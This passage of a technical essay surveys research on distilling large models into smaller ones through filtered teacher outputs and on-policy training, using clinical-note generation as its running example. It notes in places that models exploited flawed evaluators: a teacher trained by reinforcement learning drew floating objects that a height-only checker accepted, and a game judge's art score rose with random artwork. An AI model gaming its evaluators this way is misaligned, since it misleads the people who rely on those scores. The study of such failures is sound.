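Baseten's revision loop continued until every evaluator passed, so the teacher with search scored 100% on every training prompt it finished. The student scored well below that. Baseten doesn't report how many prompts the loop failed to finish, or how the loop would have scored on the test notes.

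Baseten sells model training that uses these methods, so it has a reason to publish favourable comparisons. It doesn't say how many notes were in the test or give a margin of error, and the evaluators that approved the training data apparently also graded the test. The client's clinicians read outputs that the evaluators had passed, and Baseten corrected the evaluators when the clinicians found faults. However, Baseten published no clinicians' scores for the student's notes, so the notes' true quality is unknown.

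### Images from a text prompt

The best-controlled comparison comes from image generation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice and What to Trust*, trained models to draw a stated number of objects or to place one object above, below or beside another. The student was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The teacher, Flow-GRPO, was the same model after reinforcement learning had made it much better at these prompts. The evaluator was a program that draws a box around each object in an image and checks the number and position of the boxes.

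The researchers built two training sets from the same 1,000 prompts. One contained the teacher's first image for each prompt, good or bad. The other contained the first image the program accepted in up to 32 attempts. Eight attempts were enough for 917 of the prompts.

They then tested the students on 1,400 new prompts, which they had fixed before scoring any student. A different model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged the images.

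| Model, single attempt | All prompts | Positions | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.8 | 68.3 | 45.3 |
| Teacher | 85.4 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| Student trained on first images | 84.8 | 89.4 | 80.2 |
| Student trained on accepted images | 90.5 | 92.8 | 88.2 |

Without filtering, the student roughly matched its teacher. Filtering added 5.7 points, which accounts for the student's whole lead over the teacher's single attempt. It helped in all eight training runs. The gain was larger for counts, where the teacher made more mistakes for the filter to remove. On prompts that asked for exactly five objects, the teacher scored 56 and the student 74.

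Wang and colleagues also measured the teacher with search, on 430 prompts that they had used during development. The student scored 91.4 with one attempt, which was above the teacher's 91.1 when the program chose the better of two images but below its 93.6 when the program chose the best of four.

The choice of prompts mattered less than the filter. Wang and colleagues compared ten ways to choose the 1,000 training prompts, and the best beat a random choice within the same categories by about one point, a difference that could be due to chance. Allocating prompts by broad categories of weakness did worse than choosing at random, largely because it left too few prompts with five objects.

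Sana-1.6B, a student with a different architecture, also beat the teacher, scoring 88.1 after training on the accepted images. But when the researchers replaced the teacher with Qwen-Image, a model from another family, the student scored 83.9 and the teacher 86.1. Filtering still helped, since a student trained on Qwen-Image's first images scored 78.4. The student beat Qwen-Image on prompts with five objects, where the teacher was weak, but lost by 8 to 9 points on prompts with three or four.

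The original student's lead also disappeared on public benchmarks. On GenEval, which tests similar skills, it scored 89.7 and its teacher 93.1. The gap came entirely from object placement, which GenEval checks with the same detection rule used to reward the teacher during reinforcement learning. On two broader benchmarks, the student trailed by one to two points. Its images for a given prompt were also only 79% as diverse as the teacher's. No human rated any of the images, although scores from two other models confirmed the gain from filtering.

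### Games that have to start

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, had a model write complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. The benchmark they used had a judge, a model that views the running game, but its scores were easy to inflate. The art score rose to 1.8 times its previous level when an agent replaced plain coloured rectangles with artwork, even if the artwork was chosen at random and the game's code stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues instead used an automatic check that accepts a game only if it starts in the Godot game engine without errors.

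The teacher and student were both versions of Qwen3-14B. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 finished games. In each later round, the current model wrote eight versions of every training game. The researchers kept up to two versions of each game that started cleanly, added them to the training data and retrained Qwen3-14B. They tested each trained model on 25 games from four genres that they had left out of training.

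| Model | Starts, one attempt | Starts at least once in 32 attempts | Starts and fits the description, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 84% | 5.0% |
| After round 1 | 13.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| After round 2 | 30.9% | 100% | 12.4% |
| After round 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 14.4% |

Three further training runs gave similar results, with an average of 43.7% after the third round. In every round, the student clearly outperformed a single attempt by the model that wrote its training data, but it never came near that model's success rate with 32 attempts.

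The last column, the closest measure of true quality, comes from a model that took no part in training and compared each game's code with its description. By this measure the student improved nearly threefold, while the rate of clean starts rose nearly fivefold. The share of starting games that also fit their description therefore fell from 57% to 34%. Some of this fall may reflect harder games that had previously failed to start. But the filter only checked whether a game started, and most of the improvement appeared there.

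Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a lenient filter that required only that Godot could open the project and quit. This filter accepted 887 of 888 candidates, of which 73 would have started cleanly. Training on 67 of its accepted games, 54 of them broken, gave a success rate of 8.6%, about the same as the starting model. Training on 67 games from the strict filter gave 13.6%, and even eight raised the rate to 11.3%. Adding 67 copies of the original finished games lowered the rate to 5.6%, so the benefit didn't come from extra training data alone.

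### The price of a false positive

Zhou and colleagues then used APPS, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, to measure the effect of precision. The starting model, a lightly trained Qwen3-4B, solved 20.4% of 470 new problems in one attempt. After training on programs that passed every test, it solved 25.5%. Training on an equal number of programs that passed at least half their tests, but not all, raised the starting score by 2.1 points. Training on programs that were valid code but failed at least one test did not raise it.

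In a more controlled version of the experiment, the researchers used the same problems and kept the number of training programs at 1,300, but replaced some of the correct programs with wrong ones. The table shows the gain over the starting model, averaged over 23 training runs. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Correct programs in the training data | Gain, points | Proportional gain, points |
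|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Training data that is half correct therefore gives about half the benefit. If the same rule held for clinical notes, training on notes selected by the judge from the precision formula would give 82% of the possible gain on the easier transcripts and 27% on the hard ones. That is a big assumption, because a wrong program fails its task, while a student still learns a lot about writing notes from one with a single wrong dose.

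Rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on the student's score. In another experiment, with 48 attempts per problem, hiding three quarters of the correct programs changed the score by 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the training programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. The comparison depends on a large supply of correct programs, because Zhou and colleagues kept the number of examples for each problem the same. If a judge were so strict that it left some problems with no examples, the student would also miss whatever it could have learned from those problems.

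Wrong examples hurt the student more than missing ones. In a rerun, deleting the wrong quarter of the programs raised the student's score by 1.3 points compared with keeping it, even though the student then trained on fewer programs. Replacing it with copies of correct programs raised the score by 2.6 points. This supports discarding doubtful notes when there are plenty of others for similar transcripts. It also suggests that the reward model from the earlier comparison of evaluators would be a good filter, since it accepted only 2% of wrong answers, though it rejected two in five correct ones.

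The same advice doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where rejecting an answer makes the model less likely to write it again, even if it was correct, rather than just leaving it out of the training data. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning, rejecting a quarter of correct programs hurt the model's attempts during training at least as much as accepting a quarter of wrong ones. Differences on new problems were too small to be conclusive.

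More search helped the student only when the filter was strict. With the size of the training set fixed, increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 raised the student's score by 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test. When the filter also accepted partly working programs, the gain was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The student trained with the strict filter and 8 attempts scored higher than the one trained with the lenient filter and 32.

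The proportional rule describes average performance when the false positives are ordinary failures. False positives that share a flaw can damage one skill much more, as Wang and colleagues found with images of one object on top of another. Their box-checking program compared only the heights of the two objects, so it accepted objects floating in mid-air. The teacher often drew these because its reinforcement learning had used a similar rule. On a test of whether the objects touched, the teacher scored 77 and the original model scored 94.

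Wang and colleagues included 119 "on top of" prompts in a training set of 1,000 and used a better check, in which a second model confirmed contact. The student scored 89.9 on the contact test. When they replaced 98 of the images for those prompts with images of floating objects that the box-checking program accepted, the score fell to 76.1. The student's score on the main test, which covered counts and other positions, changed by at most one point. A clinic that tracked only its average score could miss the same problem with drug allergies, for example.

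### DeepSeek-R1 and its small students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models that it had trained by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about 600,000 of these examples were solutions to mathematics, code, science and logic problems. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, checking some with fixed rules and others with a model that compared them with a reference answer. It also removed solutions that were hard to read.

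An earlier version of R1, from after a first stage of reinforcement learning, wrote these solutions, so that version, not the final R1, is the proper teacher for comparison. DeepSeek also trained its own large model on the same data before a last stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives single-attempt scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

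| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version that wrote the solutions | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Large model trained on the data | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within two points of its teacher in mathematics but trailed by 6 to 9 points in science and programming. The large model trained on the same data beat its teacher by four points on AIME and scored about the same on the other tests. These results fit the idea that training on filtered data can take a model past its own first attempt if the model is big enough to learn from all the data. But the data also included about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and DeepSeek didn't train a student on unfiltered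 solutions, so how much the filtering contributed is unknown.

The teacher would have scored higher with search. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the final R1 reached 86.7% by majority vote, and at least one attempt was correct on 90.0% of problems. Majority voting also raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score, to 83.3%. Even a single attempt by this student includes some search, because DeepSeek trained it on the reasoning as well as the answer. The mathematics examples in its training data average about 6,000 tokens and often include checks and changes of approach. The clinic's student would be trained only on the finished note, without the reasoning behind it.

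DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the student trained on R1's data. In later tests on small models, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning usually beat training on a teacher's outputs, and that training on the outputs first and then using reinforcement learning worked best. Which method works better probably depends on how much the teacher can do that the student couldn't learn to do without it, and DeepSeek's teacher was about twenty times the size of its 32-billion-parameter student.

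Results are also mixed for *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes an answer and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached 62% and 79% of an 8-billion-parameter teacher's average score in mathematics. Adding a check for correct answers brought the best 4-billion student to within 5.4 points of the teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion student trained with a modified method averaged 76.1 on six tasks, above its 30-billion teacher's 73.8, while the standard method left the student below the teacher. That teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the difference in size is smaller than it looks. Neither method trains on gold outputs, but both results show how much the outcome can depend on the training method when the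 teacher stays the same.

### How close any student comes to the search

The next table gives the reported scores for the main experiments. The search scores assume different numbers of attempts, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Teacher, single attempt | Student, single attempt | Teacher with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten, emergency charts | 63.6 | 84.8 | not reported |
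| Wang and colleagues, development prompts | about 86 | 91.4 | 93.6 (best of 4) |
| Zhou and colleagues, games, round 1 | 8.8 | 13.6 | 84 (32 attempts) |
| Zhou and colleagues, games, round 3 | 30.9 | 42.2 | 100 (32 attempts) |
| Zhou and colleagues, APPS | 20.4 | 25.5 | 41.5 (8 attempts) |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32-billion student, AIME | 74.0 | 72.6 | 90.0 (64 attempts, final R1) |

Every student except DeepSeek's beat its teacher's single attempt, but none matched its teacher's score with search where that was measured. On APPS, the student kept about a quarter of the gain from making eight attempts. The image student kept about 70% of the gain from choosing the best of four images, but it would keep a smaller share of the gain from a longer search.

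A student came closest to matching a teacher in the third round of the games experiment. With eight attempts at each game, the starting model had produced working versions of 48 of the 111 training games, or 43%. The third-round student succeeded on 42% of the test games with one attempt at each. The two sets of games seem about equally hard, since the starting model's single-attempt success rate was 8.2% on one and 8.8% on the other. After three rounds of training, one attempt therefore seems to succeed about as often as eight attempts by the starting model. But by then the student had a better teacher, the second-round model, which wrote the new training data for the third round and produced working versions of 101 of the 111 games with eight attempts.

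Most of the clear wins over a teacher also involve a student the same size as the teacher. The games and APPS experiments trained a model on its own outputs, and the main image student was the model from which its teacher had been made. The clinic wants a small student of a much larger general-purpose model, and all the favourable evidence in the table for that case comes from Baseten. DeepSeek's students were also much smaller than their teacher and fell short of it, but they had to learn a far wider range of problems. A small student may master a narrow task with fixed rules much more easily than a general model can follow those rules from a prompt. Baseten could measure how much of the search's benefit its student keeps by running the revision loop on the test transcripts and having clinicians grade the resulting notes alongside the student's.

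## Why a small student falls short of its training outputs

Every gold output passes the evaluator, so a student that reproduced the distribution of gold outputs exactly would pass every time. A simple measure of how far a student is from doing so is the *total variation distance*,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_A, s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |\pi_A(y) - s(y)|,$$

where $\pi_A$ is the distribution of gold outputs and $s$ is the student's. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. The gold distribution gives the set of accepted outputs a probability of 1. If the distance is $e$, the student must give that set at least $1-e$, so it passes at least that often. If only 82% of the gold outputs are correct, the same argument guarantees that at least $0.82-e$ of the student's outputs are correct. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical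 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a similar bound for any quality score between 0 and 1, using a related measure called the Hellinger distance.

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with two good notes, 80% of gold notes are in full sentences and 20% are in bullet points. A student that always writes bullet points is at a distance of 0.8, so the bound guarantees a pass rate of only 20%, but the student passes every time. A student can copy its training data badly and still perform well, as long as the differences don't lead to rejected outputs.

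SFT minimises a different quantity, the divergence $D(\pi_A \,\|\, s)$, and this gives a bound in terms of the training loss. Suppose the divergence is $K$ bits per note. Sorting notes into "accepted" and "rejected" and ignoring everything else can only lower it. After sorting, the gold distribution has probability 1 on "accepted" and the student has its pass rate, so the divergence is $\log_2(1/\text{pass rate})$. It follows that

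$$\text{pass rate} \ge 2^{-K}.$$

The clinic's hypothetical student passes 60% of the time, which implies a divergence of at least $\log_2(1/0.6)$, or 0.74 bits, over an entire note. The divergence could be that small, while the unpredictable wording of a 500-token note contributes hundreds of bits to the loss. The loss curve can therefore look almost flat even though the student still fails 40% of its notes.

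### Errors in a long output

Suppose that at each token the student has a 0.05% chance of an error that spoils the whole output, independently of the other tokens. It then spoils

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{500} \approx 22\%$$

of outputs 500 tokens long, 39% of those with 1,000 tokens and 95% of those with 6,000.

Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,000 tokens, and its 32-billion-parameter student solves 94% of the problems in MATH-500. If its solutions were that long, it would need a fatal error rate of about 0.001% per token. It probably makes more errors than that and corrects many of them. On other tasks, models do worse than the calculation predicts. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark in which models carry out long procedures, used each model's accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict its accuracy at greater lengths, assuming a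 constant error rate per entry. Actual accuracy was generally lower, so the error rate seems to rise as an output gets longer.

In theory, the problem is less severe than the calculation suggests. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that the performance lost by copying an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps, even if the learner can ask the expert questions. That result counts losses at every step, so one early mistake can add a loss at each step that follows. A clinical note gets a single verdict, so the loss grows at most linearly.

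Even linear growth isn't inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training with the same loss as SFT when the student is able to represent the expert exactly. With $n$ examples, and $|\Pi|$ possible models for training to choose from, the squared Hellinger distance between student and expert is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The length of the output doesn't appear in the formula. Long outputs become a particular problem when no setting of the student's parameters can reproduce the expert, which is likely for a small student of a much larger teacher.

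### A student too small for its training data

When the student can't fit all its training outputs, SFT may settle on a worse compromise than the best one available. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model writes strings of $H$ zeros and ones and has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. For most prompts the right output is a series of fair coin flips, but for one prompt in $H$ it is all ones. Setting $\theta$ to 0 is exactly right for the common prompts and wrong only for the rare one, yet training sets $\theta$ to 1. With $\theta$ at 0, the rare prompt would add loss at each of its $H$ tokens, which makes up for its rarity. With $\theta$ at 1, the error on the common prompts is spread so thinly over their tokens that it adds little loss. The trained model is therefore noticeably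 wrong on nearly every prompt, even with unlimited data.

In this example, training produces a squared error larger than the best possible by a factor proportional to $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can have the same problem. For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method that reduces the factor to about $\sqrt{H}$. They also showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method that returns a model from the same class can do better in the worst case. Because these results are about specially built examples, they show that a clinic's student could, for example, lose accuracy on ordinary notes to fit a few unusual ones, but not that it does.

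Measurements of real models also find that better teachers can produce worse students, an effect called the *capacity gap*. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to match the full probabilities of various teachers on ordinary web text. They predict the student's loss $L_S$ on that text to within about 1% with the formula

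$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ the student's size, $D_S$ the number of training tokens, and $\tilde L_S$ the loss the student would have reached on the same amount of data without a teacher. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, which measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. Past some point, the increase in the second term is larger than the decrease in the first.

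In this formula, the teacher's size matters only through the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the gap between teacher and student as a gap in learning ability, which depends only partly on size. In some of their runs, the student outperformed the teacher. They measured loss during pretraining, with no evaluator and no selection of outputs, so the formula's constants can't be used to predict a clinic's pass rate.

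The best-known evidence on reasoning comes from a setup closer to training on gold outputs. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. They compared long, reflective solutions with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

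| Student size | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with fewer than about 3 billion parameters did better with the simpler data, and larger ones did better with the more sophisticated data. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general one of the same size, which suggests that missing knowledge is part of the cause. For the 3-billion-parameter student, mixing one part long solutions with four parts short ones gave a score of 45.9, better than either alone. *Through the Valley* (2025) also found that small models can get worse after training on a limited amount of long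 reasoning. It suggests that they quickly copy the lengthy reflection and then have more text in which to make mistakes.

In April 2026, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase reran these comparisons in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and added each student's score before training. Most of the students did worse after training than before, so the original comparisons had mostly been of how much training harmed them. Kajitsuka and colleagues also objected that the original training data included only problems that both teachers had solved. A real developer would use everything a teacher got right, and a stronger teacher would supply more examples, including harder ones.

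Kajitsuka and colleagues then trained students on all of each teacher's correct solutions to 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead. Training now usually helped. Among the tasks where it helped consistently, they found signs of a capacity gap in 8 of 11 when comparing a large teacher with a smaller one, but in only 2 of 10 when comparing long reasoning with short. When one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. The capacity gap seems real, but it is often too small to justify choosing a weak teacher.

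There are exceptions. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion, and finds no simple rule for matching teachers to students. For the clinic, the most useful lesson from this dispute is probably to score the untrained student too, with the ten criteria in its prompt.

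### Contexts missing from the training data

During SFT, the student predicts each token of a gold note after reading the correct tokens before it. When it writes a note itself, it reads its own tokens instead. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Suppose the student writes "No known allergies" near the top of the note for the patient who reacted to penicillin. No gold note contains such a mistake, so the student has never seen one corrected, and it may leave out a later penicillin warning to keep the note consistent with the error. A self-driving car that has learned only from good drivers has the same problem, because they rarely show it how to recover when it drifts off the road.

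Learning to recover from errors could matter a lot. Suppose a student has a 0.05% chance per token of making an error that ruins the note unless repaired. Without repairs, it would ruin 22% of 500-token notes. If it repaired half of these errors, it would ruin 12%.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2015 about how much exposure bias matters in practice. The bound $2^{-K}$ is one reason to doubt that it matters much. The divergence $K$ is the sum of the student's extra losses along gold notes, so a student whose extra losses are small enough must have a high pass rate. However badly it would behave after a mistake, it makes few of them. Exposure bias therefore does the most harm to a student that is already too weak to fit its training data, and the two problems are hard to separate in an experiment.

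### Targets the student would rarely write

A gold note may also be so unlike the student's own writing that the student learns little from it. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, tested this with mathematics solutions from two teachers, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They built two training sets from the same 12,000 problems, one with the solutions to which the student assigned the highest probability and one with those to which it assigned the lowest, and trained students on each.

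After one pass through the data, the probable solutions gave better results on nearly every benchmark at every size. The next table shows the scores on MATH500 after five passes.

| Student size | Most probable solutions | Least probable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| 3 billion | 66.8 | 58.6 |
| 4 billion | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| 7 billion | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| 8 billion | 92.0 | 93.0 |

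Across the ten benchmarks, training on the improbable solutions gave better results in six comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter student and nine for the 8-billion-parameter one. After training on them, the smaller students tended to repeat the question or get stuck on a line of reasoning. Improbable solutions contain more that is new to the student, but the student needs enough capacity and training to use it.

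These are the best scores from 20 checkpoints per run, and several of the benchmarks are small, so some of the small advantages of improbable solutions may be noise. Most of the students were Qwen models, which probably assigned higher likelihoods to the Qwen teacher's solutions. If so, the experiment partly compares two teachers.

If a search finds several accepted notes for one transcript, choosing the one to which the student assigns the highest probability takes only one extra forward pass per note. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies a narrower version of this test to corrections of a student's failed solutions. It selects the correct ones whose first steps after the error the student is most likely to reproduce. This method had the highest average accuracy of those tested on two students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *TeacherGRPO*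 (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to make the teacher's reasoning shorter and easier for the student to follow. Baseten's revision loop could also keep the gold notes close to the student's writing if it started from the student's drafts instead of Gemini's.

### On-policy distillation

The main alternative is to train the student on text it wrote itself. In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher doesn't write a target. It only evaluates the student's choices:

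1. Give the student a prompt and let it write an output.
2. Run the teacher over that output and record the probability it would have given to each token, after the tokens the student had already written.
3. For each token, subtract the log of the student's probability from the log of the teacher's.
4. Make the student more likely to choose tokens with a positive difference and less likely to choose those with a negative one.
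5. Have the updated student write new outputs, and repeat.

If the student begins the allergy line with "No" at a probability of 0.40 and the teacher would have done so at 0.01, the difference in natural logs is $\ln(0.01/0.40)$, or about $-3.7$. The update makes "No" less likely. If the student writes it anyway, the teacher's probabilities for the following tokens show what to do next, which a set of gold notes never does. On average, the procedure minimises the divergence of the student from the teacher on the student's own text,

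$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim s}\left[\sum_t D\big(s(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

This addresses both unfamiliar contexts and unlikely targets, since the student trains in contexts it actually reaches and gets guidance on words it might actually write. But the target is $\pi$, the teacher's ordinary distribution, rather than $\pi_A$. Even with perfect training, the student would only match the teacher's single attempt, which satisfies a physician 31% of the time in the clinic's first example, compared with 86% for the teacher with search. To provide a better target, the teacher needs something extra in its prompt, such as a rubric. The method also uses the teacher's token probabilities, so a clinic couldn't easily apply it with a closed model like Gemini.

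### Two ceilings

*Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026) measured how far on-policy distillation can raise the accuracy of small students. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were smaller models from the same family. Some students answered directly, while others reasoned at length first. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. "Many attempts" counts a problem as solved if at least one of 48 attempts was correct, or one of 32 on the easiest benchmark.

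| Student | Before, one attempt | Before, many attempts | After, one attempt | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| 4B, reasoning | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.7 |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 85.7 |

In all 27 combinations of student size, benchmark and training setup, the trained student solved fewer problems in a single attempt than the untrained student could solve at least once in many attempts. The study calls the untrained student's result a ceiling, and the teacher's accuracy a second one. "Ceiling" may be too strong a word for the first limit. To exceed it, a student would have to solve on nearly every attempt almost every problem it had previously solved even once, and the students ended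 well short of that. The games student from the previous section, which trained on accepted outputs, also stayed far below its starting model's success rate over many attempts.

The source of the gains is a more direct sign of a limit. At most an eighth of a student's improvement came from problems it had never solved before training, although these made up 23% to 60% of the total. An important exception was the hardest benchmark, where the share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter reasoning student could solve at least once rose from 40% to 70%.

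The reasoning students also often failed to finish. Early in training, the share of the 4-billion-parameter student's outputs that ended their reasoning fell from 62% to 21%, and the smaller students' shares fell further. The teacher gave stopping a high probability at most of the places where a student stopped. But along a typical output that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million, so training on such outputs didn't teach the student to stop. Training mainly preserved stops that came after a right answer, and the smallest student had made few of those. Many unfinished outputs already contained the right number. Students that answered directly kept finishing normally, and they are the better comparison for a clinic's student that writes only the note.

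Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, found that training can make a student less likely to solve a problem when it has many attempts. On one mathematics competition, a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score rose 7.8 points with one attempt and fell 16.7 points with 1,024. This can happen if, for example, training raises the student's chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from 50% to 70% and lowers its chance on another from 1% to 0.1%. Its average for a single attempt then rises from 25.5% to about 35%. But with 1,024 attempts, the untrained student almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one has only a 64% chance of solving the harder one.

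Ge and colleagues saw such reversals in 22 of 32 mathematics comparisons but in none of the 32 on programming and factual questions, where gains were often larger with many attempts than with one. The clinic's student makes one attempt, so such a loss would affect it only if the clinic later used the student to search for new training notes.

### When the teacher can't help

On-policy distillation moves part of the unfamiliar-context problem from the student to the teacher, which has to judge text it would not have written. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student start solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and became less confident about the next token. It remained much more confident when continuing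 its own text.

When the teacher is uncertain, it gives many tokens similar probabilities, which barely separate the student's good choices from its bad ones. The update then mostly reinforces what the student already does, and the student's outputs move further from text the teacher predicts well. When Liu and colleagues raised the length limit on the student's training outputs, accuracy improved between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000, and fell clearly at 39,000.

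The proposed remedy adds a reward for tokens after which the teacher will be more confident. At each uncertain position, it compares several tokens the student might write and looks one step ahead. For a 7-billion-parameter student, this added an average of 2.6 points over six mathematics and programming benchmarks, and 4.9 points on one competition with the 39,000-token limit. A 500-token clinical note is probably much too short for the decline to matter.

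### Combining gold outputs with the student's own

Gold outputs can still show the student a solution it would never find by itself. Two methods from 2026 use a few gold outputs alongside training on the student's own text.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection*, add one teacher solution to each step of on-policy distillation. They sample several solutions from the teacher and keep the correct one that overlaps most with the student's high-probability tokens. If none is correct, they give the teacher the answer and prompt it to derive the solution naturally. The student learns from its own attempt and the teacher's solution.

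On AIME 2025, this raised average accuracy from 26.7% to 29.2% with four candidates, and to 30.0% with two candidates and the extra step for failed problems. The test had 30 problems with four attempts each, so the larger gain is 36 correct attempts out of 120 instead of 32, which could easily be chance. The teacher and student had about the same number of parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about students much smaller than their teachers.

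Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, use gold outputs only where the student is stuck:

1. Have the student attempt each problem several times, and select the problems it almost never solves.
2. Ask a stronger model for solutions to those problems and keep the ones that pass a check.
3. Rank the accepted solutions by how probable they are under the student, ignoring the most and least predictable tokens, and keep the top few.
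4. Train the student on these for a short time with the SFT loss.
5. Return to reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, and repeat the selection from time to time.

With DeepSeek-V4 as the stronger model, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 40.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 36.9% for reinforcement learning alone. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.6%, compared with 39.7%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 26.7%.

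Xu and colleagues also compared SFT with on-policy distillation inside the same procedure, using solutions from the student's own model, prompted with a summary of its past failures. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 38.5% with SFT on the selected solutions and 36.7% with on-policy distillation, and SFT also did better at the other sizes. This is likely because the teacher has nothing useful to correct when the student never gets near a solution. Selected solutions seem most valuable on prompts where this happens, and on-policy training on prompts the student can already solve sometimes.

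### The constitution experiment

Both hybrids were tested on mathematics or simulated tasks. In March 2026, Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* compared training on gold outputs with on-policy training, using a shortened version of the written principles that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which is much closer to a rubric. Baseten trained the student, Qwen3-4B, on prompts about violence, crime and privacy, and never showed it the constitution directly.

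In iterative SFT, a judge checked the student's answers against the constitution, and the revision loop ran for three rounds. In on-policy self-distillation, a frozen copy of the same model, with the whole constitution in its prompt, supplied token probabilities for the student's answers. In a third method, the frozen copy also wrote the answers. The fourth method was reinforcement learning, with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

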